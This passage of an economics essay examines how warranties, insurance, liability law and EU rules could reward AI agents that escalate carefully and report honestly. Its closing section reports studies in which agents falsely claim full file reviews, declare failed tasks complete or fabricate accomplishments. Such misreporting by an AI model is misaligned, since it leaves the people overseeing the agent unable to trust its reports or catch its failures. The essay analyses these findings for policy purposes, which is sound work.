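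A vendor could warrant faithful reporting by paying the buyer a fixed sum whenever a work report contradicts the log, even if the buyer has lost nothing. Buyers could look for contradictions with a detector like Yang and colleagues'. But the warranty might be very expensive. If 37% of reports were unfaithful, as in their sample, a firm that receives 1,000 reports a year could claim $3,700 even at only $10 per unfaithful report. The buyer would also need its own copy of the log, since otherwise the company that has to pay would hold the evidence.

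### The buyer's share of the care

The owner of an AI agent can prevent many losses by keeping backups, restricting the agent's permissions and reading requests before approving them. A warranty that repays every loss gives the owner less reason to take these precautions, but without any warranty the vendor has less reason to build an agent that avoids causing losses. Economists call this problem double moral hazard. Each side can neglect its part because the other side can't observe the neglect and bears some of the loss.

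In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985), Cooper and Ross use double moral hazard to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a buyer's loss. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (1988), they describe the best warranty as one that balances the seller's incentive to provide quality and the buyer's incentive to take care.

In the earlier example, suppose the owner can take precautions that cost $100 a year and reduce the chance of the $10,000 loss by two percentage points, saving $200 on average. The owner will take them only if the warranty leaves at least half of the loss uncovered. The vendor's feature costs $150 and saves $400, so the vendor will provide it only if the warranty covers at least 37.5% of the loss. A warranty that covers between 37.5% and 50% therefore keeps both sides careful, provided buyers can prove every failure. If they can prove only half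 of the failures, the vendor has to promise to cover between 75% and 100% of the loss to have the same effect.

For some products, no warranty share will lead both the owner and the vendor to take care. If the owner's precautions cost $140, the owner will take them only when bearing at least 70% of the loss. That leaves the vendor with at most 30%, which is too little to make the vendor careful.

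Warranty conditions can help when the vendor is able to check them. A warranty might require the owner to keep daily backups or leave the approval step on. Requiring people to think before they approve is much harder. If the warranty covers actions the customer approved, the vendor is insuring customers who click yes without reading. If it doesn't, the vendor gains from an agent that asks for approval of everything, because each approval moves the risk to the customer.

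Cooper and Ross also consider why cover usually shrinks over time and ends well before the product wears out. They show that, under certain conditions, a two-period warranty can lead both sides to take as much care as they would if each could observe the other. Unlike the maker of a washing machine, the vendor of an AI agent chooses the product's quality again after the sale, with every new model. If cover declined over time, the vendor's incentive to be careful would therefore be weakest for the customers who had stayed longest.

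### What vendors promise

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf. Customers must also provide suitable oversight, including giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must raise any error with the bank or payment provider.

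Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave customers to decide where human review is appropriate. They warn that factual statements in a model's output may be false, incomplete or misleading, and tell customers to check them independently. An agent's report that it has finished a task and run the tests seems to be such a statement.

OpenAI's broader contract with businesses is the OpenAI Services Agreement. The table uses its May 2025 version.

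| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None: the service comes "as is" |
| Accuracy of outputs | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Lawsuits by outsiders that the vendor will cover | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| General limit on what a customer can recover | Payments over the previous 12 months | Fees over the previous 12 months |

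Neither company promises to pay when an agent fails to escalate or gives a false account of its work. OpenAI's promise about documentation comes closest. If the documentation said that an agent always asks before making a payment, and the agent paid without asking, a customer could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. A vendor could create a warranty for a control feature by describing the feature precisely, but such a promise also gives the vendor a reason to describe it vaguely.

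The exclusions also cover some typical losses from an agent failing to ask a question it should have asked. Anthropic does not pay for indirect losses, which it says include lost data, revenue and business, so a customer whose agent deleted a table of orders would probably recover little. OpenAI's business terms still excluded indirect losses such as lost profits in August 2026, when ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured them.

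The limit weakens the vendor's incentive even for losses that the contracts cover. In the earlier example, a customer who pays $2,000 a year can recover at most $2,000 of a $10,000 loss. Careful escalation then saves the vendor only $80 in expected claims (4% of $2,000) but still costs $150. The feature would pay for itself only with customers who spend at least $3,750 a year, even if they could prove every failure.

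Other vendors set similar limits. Google's terms for its Gemini API, which gives developers access to its models, limit claims to what the customer paid for the API in the previous 12 months, as quoted by ConductAtlas. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, also sets the limit at 12 months' fees in its terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

Vendors are more generous about copyright and other intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend customers against certain claims and to pay what the customer owes as a result, and their general limits on liability don't apply to these promises. Tomei and colleagues say AI companies have resorted to such unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Vendors will evidently accept open-ended risks when customers insist.

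Grossman's theory fits intellectual property claims better than it fits escalation. A third party has to bring the claim, and a court judgment or settlement determines what the vendor owes. The vendor runs the defence, so it doesn't have to take the customer's word for what happened. OpenAI's promise also addresses double moral hazard, because it doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

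By Grossman's reasoning, buyers should treat the lack of a warranty for escalation as a bad sign, but that sign can't help them choose between vendors that all refuse to offer one. Limits on liability are also common well beyond AI. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* lists this type of clause for 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. A vendor with an excellent agent might use the same wording as everyone else because its lawyers advised it, or because it feared claims it could neither confirm nor disprove.

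Grossman himself was surprised that warranties were not more common. He observed that people buy health insurance, but seldom from their doctor, and usually can't buy theft insurance from the company that sold them a burglar alarm.

### Insurers enter and withdraw

An insurer can pay for losses that a vendor refuses to cover. In February 2026, AIUC, which also issues the AIUC-1 certificate, announced a policy for ElevenLabs, whose voice agents answer customers' calls and make sales. According to *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the agents first went through more than 5,000 simulations of attacks and other difficult situations, which gave insurers a basis for judging the risk. The policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, including when they give someone incorrect information.

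The announcement doesn't name the insurers or give the price, the maximum payment or the exclusions. Those details would determine how much the policy rewards careful agents. Incorrect information, the example given, is also one of the easier failures to insure, because a caller who relied on it has a reason to complain. Nobody outside the company would complain if an agent told its own operator that it had updated 500 customer records when it had updated only 400.

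Other insurers were trying to reduce their exposure. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was seen as too much of a "black box".

Riedenstein gives a lawsuit against Google as an example of the claims that worry insurers. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued for $110 million, saying that false AI-generated statements in Google's search results had cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. If insurers charged each customer $100 a year, a single $110 million payment would use up a year's premiums from 1.1 million customers.

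Insurance exclusions for AI might improve human control by making businesses bear more of the risk. If a company's general insurance covers its agent's mistakes and costs the same whichever agent it uses, the company has little financial reason to pay extra for careful escalation. If the insurer excludes AI, the company faces an expected loss of $500 a year with the careless agent and $100 with the careful one, so it has a reason to look for the careful one. But the exclusion doesn't help it tell which agent is careful.

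Riedenstein quotes two business advisers who responded to the prospect of losing insurance cover by telling companies to keep people in charge of high-impact decisions. One also recommended audit trails, which are records of what a system did. Two advisers' recommendations are weak evidence of what companies will do, but they show that the prospect of losing cover can bring human-control features into discussions about money.

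### How premiums could reward careful agents

Suppose an insurer covers the $10,000 loss and can tell which agents are careful. Before adding its own costs, it would charge $100 a year for the careful agent and $500 for the careless one. A buyer would save $400 in premiums by choosing the careful agent, which costs $150 more. If the insurer can't tell them apart and each kind makes up half the market, it will charge everyone $300, and the careful agent will again be the more expensive choice.

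Grossman made a similar point about burglar alarms. Insurance rewards better products only if its price depends on who sold the product, and he thought insurers rarely set prices this way. If they did, their prices could also inform people who weren't buying insurance. A shopkeeper who can't interpret an audit report would understand that one agent costs five times as much to insure as another.

Tomei and colleagues write that when commercial property premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. They add that cyber insurers reduce premiums for firms with good security and may refuse to cover those without it. Riedenstein credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) standard practice.

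Insurance can also reduce how much customers have to prove. A policy on a company's own losses could pay whenever an agent deletes data the company needed, without anyone deciding whether the agent should have asked first. Premiums would then reflect the losses customers notice, including many they could not have proved under a warranty. The break-even figure would still be 37.5%, so careful escalation would save less than it costs if customers noticed a smaller share of the losses it prevents. False reports would remain the hardest failures to price, because they reduce the number of losses anyone notices.

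An insurer could also back a vendor's warranty. This would make a small company's promise more believable, since the company might otherwise go bankrupt before paying thousands of claims. But if the insurer charged every vendor the same, a careless vendor could offer a generous warranty without paying for its own failures, and buyers could no longer use warranties to judge which vendors are reliable.

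### Short histories and shared failures

An insurer needs a record of past losses to set prices, but AI models don't stay on sale for long. Suppose an insurer has 20 customers using each of the two agents for six months before new models replace the agents. It has a 90% chance of seeing no losses from the careful agent and a 60% chance of seeing none from the careless one, so six months without losses would be weak evidence that an agent is careful. With 200 customers for each agent, the chances fall to 37% and under 1%, so the same record would be much stronger evidence. Large insurers therefore have an advantage, as do groups of insurers that share their claims records.

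Simulations can partly replace the missing history, but an insurer still has to estimate financial losses from their results. An agent that fails 50 out of 5,000 simulated tests has a 1% failure rate in those tests. To set a premium, the insurer must also know how often such situations arise in ordinary work and how much each failure costs.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 10,000 customers each have a separate 1% chance a year of losing $10,000, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. But thousands of customers may use the same model, and Tomei and colleagues warn that failures in shared AI components could spread across industries. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update harms all 10,000 customers at once. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer has to be able to pay $100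 million in a single year. If keeping that sum available costs 5% a year, it adds $500 to each customer's premium, on top of the expected loss of $100. Careful agents might still earn a discount, but many buyers would go without insurance.

Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help. Investors in these bonds receive interest and agree to lose some of their money if a specified disaster happens, so the insurer doesn't have to bear the whole loss. Defining the disaster is difficult. Some bonds pay when a measurable event occurs, whatever the actual losses, so the payout may not match the losses. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, when a faulty security update disabled computers around the world, as an example.

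Requiring human approval could make failures shared by many agents less severe. If a faulty update leads 10,000 agents to attempt the same harmful action, and each has to ask a different person first, some of those people will refuse. An insurer has more reason to value this than any single customer does, because the refusals reduce the number of losses it has to cover at once. The benefit disappears if the update also stops the agents from asking, or if people approve everything out of habit.

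Insured buyers may also take less care, as they might with a warranty. Insurers usually respond by making the buyer pay the first part of any loss, or by requiring precautions as a condition of cover. In the earlier example, the owner would keep taking the $100 precautions only if the policy left them to pay half the loss. That may be more than a small business can afford, which is why it wanted insurance.

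Insurance conditions are cheaper for the buyer, but insurers will tend to choose conditions they can easily verify. They can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, and they could similarly require an approval step for large payments. Insurance may therefore lead companies to install more approval prompts without giving vendors much reason to improve the judgement behind them.

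## The case for liability law and minimum standards

No vendor has to offer a warranty, apply for a certificate or sell an agent that an insurer would approve. People outside the sales contract, such as a supplier whose bank details an agent overwrites, may have no promise to rely on. Supporters of legal rules argue that private remedies reach only the vendors that choose to take part and the harms buyers care about, and that only law can deal with the rest.

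Liability makes a vendor pay after its product has caused harm, while a minimum standard keeps a product off the market unless it reaches a set quality. In Zhang and colleagues' two-vendor model, standards suited uses where errors hurt almost everyone, and liability suited markets where buyers understand little. Both require an outsider to discover what the buyer could not, since a court has to work out what went wrong and a regulator has to measure quality in advance.

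### When a minimum standard helps

Hayne Leland extended Akerlof's analysis to licensing in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). He found that minimum standards raise welfare in some cases, though they are not generally the best possible solution. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard in his model raises the average quality on sale but also removes sellers.

Both effects appear in Akerlof's market, where car quality was spread evenly from 0 to 2, buyers valued each car at 1.5 times what its owner did, and no cars sold. If inspectors keep cars below 0.5 off the market, owners of cars between 0.5 and 1.5 will sell at a price of 1.5. Those cars have an average quality of 1, so they are worth 1.5 to a buyer, and half of all cars change hands.

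| Lowest quality allowed | Share of cars sold | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 44% |

The best standard in this example bans a third of the cars, although an informed buyer would have been willing to buy any of them. A stricter standard does harm because the best cars are already on sale, and it only removes more cars worth trading. Shapiro likewise concluded in 1983 that the best standard generally excludes items some consumers would like to buy.

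In Leland's model, the case for standards is strongest where buyers care strongly about differences in quality, where demand responds little to price, and where extra quality costs little to provide. Buyers probably care more about quality in an agent that makes payments than in one that sorts photographs. The last condition is harder to judge, because a vendor that has trained an agent to escalate well can sell it to more customers at little extra cost, but each question the agent asks still takes up a customer's time.

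He also found that an industry setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the car example, moving the minimum from 0.67 to 1.5 raises what an average car is worth to buyers from 2 to about 2.63. If there are enough buyers, the remaining sellers can charge that much. An established AI vendor could welcome an expensive compulsory test for the same reason, if its smaller rivals cannot afford it.

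Later work weakened the case for standards. In a Federal Trade Commission working paper, Metzger agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable in a lemons market, so buyers' inability to see quality is not enough to justify one. He also found that some of Leland's results fail if suppliers' opportunity costs are decreasing.

Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, studied orange growers and concluded that if better fruit costs more to grow, a minimum standard is never part of the best feasible policy unless that policy bans all the fruit. Under their best policy, growers of good oranges reveal their quality by producing less than growers of bad ones would, and a ban on the worst growers would destroy that signal. This is a weak objection to standards for AI agents because a vendor can supply another customer with the same agent at a similar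 cost, so buyers cannot infer quality from low sales. But Chambers and Weiss also assume that no government or court can verify quality, which may be nearly true of escalation.

### Vendors that cannot pay, or do not expect to

Under liability law, the regulator doesn't have to define good escalation in advance. But liability deters carelessness only if the vendor can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a firm with $30,000 in assets. The firm will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes it liable for $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases.

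In a hypothetical example, a start-up's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage across its customers. Better testing would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 1%, reducing expected damage by $800,000. But if the start-up has only $2 million in assets, testing reduces its expected payments by just $80,000, so it will not pay for the tests. It would need $7.5 million in assets before liability made testing worthwhile.

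That figure assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so testing removes its liability. Testing is then worthwhile for a firm with $6 million. Shavell found more generally that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. But a court must then decide how much testing was enough, which outsiders cannot judge without the vendor's records.

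Poor firms also have less reason to insure. If the firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne. A law could require firms to insure, but Shavell found that compulsory insurance may make them less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. Insurers can't observe, for example, how much work a vendor puts into an agent's judgement.

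Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that ought to be in business. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, limited assets can even lead to too much care under certain conditions. This can happen only where care makes accidents less likely, not where it only makes them less severe.

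A rich vendor may still be careless if it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its AI will do to others. If everyone held the same beliefs, making the developer pay for all the harm that occurs would lead it to the right decisions. An optimistic developer expects to pay less, so it releases products that society would rather hold back.

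The same thing can happen with a single feature. In the warranty example, careful escalation cost $150 a year and cut the chance of a $10,000 loss from 5% to 1%. Suppose the vendor wrongly believes the chance without the feature is only 2%. It then expects the feature to save $100 in payments, less than the $150 cost, so it leaves the feature out even though it would have to pay for every loss in full.

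### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the old law, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new. AI vendors change their models often, so many agents could come under the new rules quickly.

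The directive treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the vendor was at fault. Vendors cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a cap of 12 months' fees would have no effect on such a claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that merely does poor work would not be defective under this test. According to the EU directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration by users. A vendor would therefore have trouble relying on a tired user's approval of the two-hundredth prompt of the day, although a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at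 fault. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider whether the product fulfilled that purpose. This could matter to a company that sells a separate program to stop agents from deleting files.

The rules on evidence help with the main weakness of warranties, which is that buyers often can't prove a failure. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the vendor to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form.

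The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Claimants can rely on a further presumption when the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. They then have to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The vendor may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

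In the warranty example, a vendor gained from careful escalation only if customers could prove at least 37.5% of failures. If the new rules raised the share they could prove from 25% to 50%, careful escalation would become the cheaper choice, even if buyers still couldn't recognise it.

These rules help only people who know that something has gone wrong, and someone who believes an agent's false report may never consult a lawyer. People have three years to start a case, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. This allows for late discovery, but in most cases the right to claim ends ten years after the product reached the market.

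The directive also does not cover most of the losses that business buyers of agents would suffer, because it provides compensation only to natural persons and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Can the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Deletes photographs that the family can restore free of charge | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
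| Deletes a shop's customer table | No, because it is professional data |
| Deletes a freelancer's files, used partly for work | No, for the same reason |
| Pays the wrong supplier | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Switches off a home's heating and makes someone ill | Yes |

In the rows marked "yes", the claimant must still establish a defect. The shopkeeper may be able to sue under contract law or national negligence rules, which the directive leaves in place. But she would not benefit from the directive's presumptions, and her contract may limit what she can recover.

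The directive partly addresses Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay. If a start-up builds its agent on a defective model from a large vendor, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. But if the model was sound and the start-up caused the harm by giving it reckless permissions, the vendor is unlikely to be liable.

Vendors also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The vendor's own knowledge does not matter, so choosing not to test an agent would not excuse the vendor. The defence could still protect vendors from claims over new kinds of failure, which buyers are least able to anticipate. Countries may remove this defence for some products.

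### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum standards for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

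Human-control measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deploying organisation to put in place.

The duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most high-risk duties, which come from the same chapter as Article 14, will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a delay from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL,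 Luxembourg's industry federation, says the purpose of the postponement was to have technical standards, guidelines and national authorities ready before enforcement began.

Article 14 requires oversight features, and the word "effectively" means that including them should not be enough. A stop button that takes ten minutes to work would fail this requirement on any sensible reading. A system that sends more approval prompts than anyone can read would arguably fail too, since Article 14 also addresses automation bias.

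Article 14 is much less clear about the agent's own judgement, because it concerns what people can do to the system more than what the system brings to their attention. Suppose an agent screening job applications is unsure whether a foreign qualification counts and rejects the candidate without flagging the case. The recruiter could have watched, overruled or stopped the agent, so every ability the article lists was available. Whether the oversight was effective depends on whether anyone could realistically have found that rejection among 5,000 others. A regulator could decide that it was not effective, but Article 14 sets no limit on how often an agent may fail to flag such cases.

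Article 14 arguably requires an agent's reports to be truthful, because a recruiter who sees only the agent's summary can't interpret the output correctly if the summary is false. But the article sets no acceptable error rate for these reports. Technical standards could set one. Until they do, a provider can more easily document its interface than prove that its agent reports faithfully.

Article 14 may also help claimants in court. If it counts as a mandatory safety rule under the Product Liability Directive, courts would presume a product defective once a claimant showed that the provider broke the rule, provided the rule was meant to prevent the harm in question. How much this presumption helped would depend on how strictly courts read the word "effectively" in Article 14.

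### Objections to standards

A standard costs money even where little can go wrong. Bockstael (1984), in *The welfare implications of minimum quality standards*, found that standards reduce net benefits when buyers can see quality before they buy. The control features that a regulator can specify most easily, such as an approval button, are also the ones that buyers can already inspect, which weakens the case for requiring them. The case for a standard is strongest for correct escalation, which is much harder to write into a rule. Even where buyers can see quality, a standard may still be justified if strangers bear the harm, since a buyer may knowingly choose an agent that endangers other people.

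Opponents can also argue that information would help buyers more than minimum standards would. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* concludes that a minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skilled workers, whereas disclosure raises it. Leland himself accepted that certification, where affordable, would probably be better than licensing. Certification lets someone who only wants to sort photographs still buy a cheap, uncertified agent, but it doesn't protect a job applicant who had no say in which agent the employer bought.

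Defenders of the EU's approach can answer the complaint about cost by noting that most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to listed high-risk uses. The Omnibus also adds some flexibility for AI inside regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission must specify which requirements may be limited for those systems, and under what conditions. But a list of uses is a crude measure of danger, since it can include a harmless scheduling tool in a hospital and omit a general-purpose agent with access to a family's savings.

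Rules can also lock in today's designs. If a law required a person to approve every deletion, a vendor would have little reason to develop an agent whose deletions users could reverse for 30 days, though many users might prefer that. Article 14 avoids much of this problem by describing what overseers must be able to do and leaving the design to the provider. But this makes the requirement vague, and cautious companies may respond by copying whichever design a technical standard describes.

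Broad wording also makes it easier to comply only on paper. An employer could appoint an overseer, give her a stop button and a training certificate, and assign her 40 agents to watch. She would have every feature the provider designed but no time to use them. The best reply is that standards and liability can cover each other's weaknesses. Shavell recommended considering safety regulation where firms lack the assets to pay, while noting that its value depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules. Liability gives a vendor a reason to care whether a feature works, even once the paperwork is complete. For the many business losses outside the Product Liability Directive, liability depends on contracts and national law.

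Guerreiro and colleagues propose a standard based on results. When the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. When the danger is low, the regulator doesn't intervene. In their model, this produces the best outcome even if the developer is too optimistic and hides its beliefs, because the decision no longer depends on how much liability the developer expects. The standard would also let a vendor try any design. The model assumes that a large enough trial produces useful information about the harm, but the trial might have to be very large for missed questions that are both rare and hard to notice.

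## Whether buyers can tell good control features from bad

The disagreement between the hidden-quality (lemons) argument and the case for reputation also depends on how easily people notice such failures. Reputation works only if buyers find out that an agent should have asked a question or that its report was false. The lemons argument assumes that buyers cannot tell how prone a product is to these failures when they choose it. Both could be partly right, since a buyer who cannot judge this at purchase might be able to a year later.

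Buyers don't have to be very observant for reputation to work. In the earlier example, careful escalation cost a vendor $2 per customer per year and was worth $10 to the buyer, and the interest rate was 10%. The buyer would then pay up to $8 above cost. An $8 premium is enough to keep the vendor careful if cutting quality carries at least a 2.5% chance each year of losing the customer. Whether reputation works therefore depends on how often buyers notice a cut in quality and whether they then leave.

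### Choosing from a pool of good and bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market to see how people choose when some AI systems are bad. They recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for each correct answer.

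Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label that was true but incomplete. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, because the score did not show that their training data were poor. The researchers expected people to get about 55% of the answers right alone, so whether it made sense to use an AI system depended on the pool and the label. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy figures, and the last column gives the measured effect of the label.

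| Lemons among the ten systems | Correct answers from a system picked at random | Correct answers from a system with a high score | Extra earnings from the label, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67.5% | 81% | 36.4 coins |
| Six | 45% | 65% | 23.8 coins |
| Nine | 22.5% | 34% | 8 coins, not statistically significant |

A gain of 36.4 coins equals about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. The label helped people avoid lemons (low-quality systems) but did not change how often they used an AI system. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, so were three of the four with high scores, and people would have done better using none of the ten.

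Participants without labels learned little about the market, even over 30 decisions. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Together, the groups with and without the label handed over 60% of their decisions when the pool had three lemons, 48% when it had six, and 33% when it had nine. The buyers in Akerlof's model would have abandoned the worst of these markets, but the participants cut back too little, so sellers of lemons would have kept a good deal of business.

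Another 30 people faced nine lemons but saw full information, which identified the one good system with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI. If they had always used the good system, they would have earned 147 more coins on average, the equivalent of about five more correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, distrusted AI or wanted to keep control, but the experiment did not separate these explanations. If the wish for control was important, some buyers would give up money for it, which is encouraging for sellers of human-control features.

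Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, which made accuracy an experience quality, but they were still poor at judging the market. Learning about escalation should be harder, because nobody tells the owner of an agent after each task whether the agent should have asked a question. The experiment provides less evidence about reputation because it replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so participants could not return to a system that had served them well or punish one that had not.

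### Advice without the right answer

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested what happens when people do not learn the right answer. They showed 1,263 people images containing 942 to 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. Participants guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. The algorithm counted dots only near the edges, where there were fewer, and assumed the rest of the image looked the same, so its estimates were always too low.

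Participants who received no other information followed the algorithm closely, on average, for all 16 rounds, even though they could compare its estimate with their own first guess each time. By the second round, even their first guesses were close to the algorithm's previous estimate. Repeated use had weakened the independent judgement they needed to assess the advice.

The researchers tried two remedies. One group learned how the algorithm worked and saw which parts of the image it had sampled. These people relied on the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve. They seem to have realised that something was wrong without knowing how to correct it. Another group learned the true number after each round, and their guesses improved. The researchers later pointed out that the European Commission's 2021 draft of Article 14 discussed training and explanation as aids to human oversight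 but did not mention feedback.

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised version of the study, is more cautious than the earlier version about calling algorithmic advice a credence good, noting that the result depends heavily on the task and setting. It also reports that the biased advice was better than participants' own average guess in 14 of the 16 rounds when they received no feedback. Most people were therefore right to give the advice some weight, although they could not tell how wrong it was. Similarly, the owner of an unreliable agent may be sensible to keep using it if the alternative is worse, and the vendor would then lose no sales over the agent's faults.

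The revised study added 302 people who received both the explanation and the true numbers. In half of their rounds, the dots were spread evenly, so the algorithm's estimates were accurate, and people followed it more closely in those rounds. With good enough feedback, then, buyers can learn when a tool is reliable as well as whether it is reliable on average. For example, an owner could learn that an agent's reports are accurate for small edits and poor for large ones, if somebody checked enough of both.

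### How often agents misreport their work

Measurements show that false reports are common enough for an attentive buyer to encounter them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in. The researchers used records of the agents' actions to see which files each agent had opened.

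The test was lenient, because an agent got credit for a whole file if it had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap, even though the researchers had asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs for each.

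| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

A buyer who counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 first, because it made just eight. But it left a gap unmentioned in 54 runs, which could mislead the buyer as badly. Claude Opus 5 disclosed more gaps than any other model but falsely reported a full review in 36 runs.

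Across all twelve models, an agent's claim of a full review was also weak evidence that it had done one. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they had claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

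*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the apps they had used. In AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% between models. With a range this wide, buyers would gain a lot from choosing well. It also helps the case for reputation, since large differences should be easier to notice.

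An agent's reluctance to declare success is not a reliable guide, however. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages declared almost every run complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those, respectively, had failed. In one case, an agent asked to return an item to Amazon received a forged confirmation that the researchers had planted, and declared the task complete without checking the status of the order.

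These rates come from tests designed to be long or difficult, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how often an ordinary report is false. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% comes from real work. Of the 162 reports behind it, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim.

Vendors know that AI agents sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include scores for false claims of completion. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours the company found in coding work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also documented agents fabricating accomplishments. Buyers can learn from these documents that the problem exists, but they can't easily compare vendors unless the vendors measure it in the same way.

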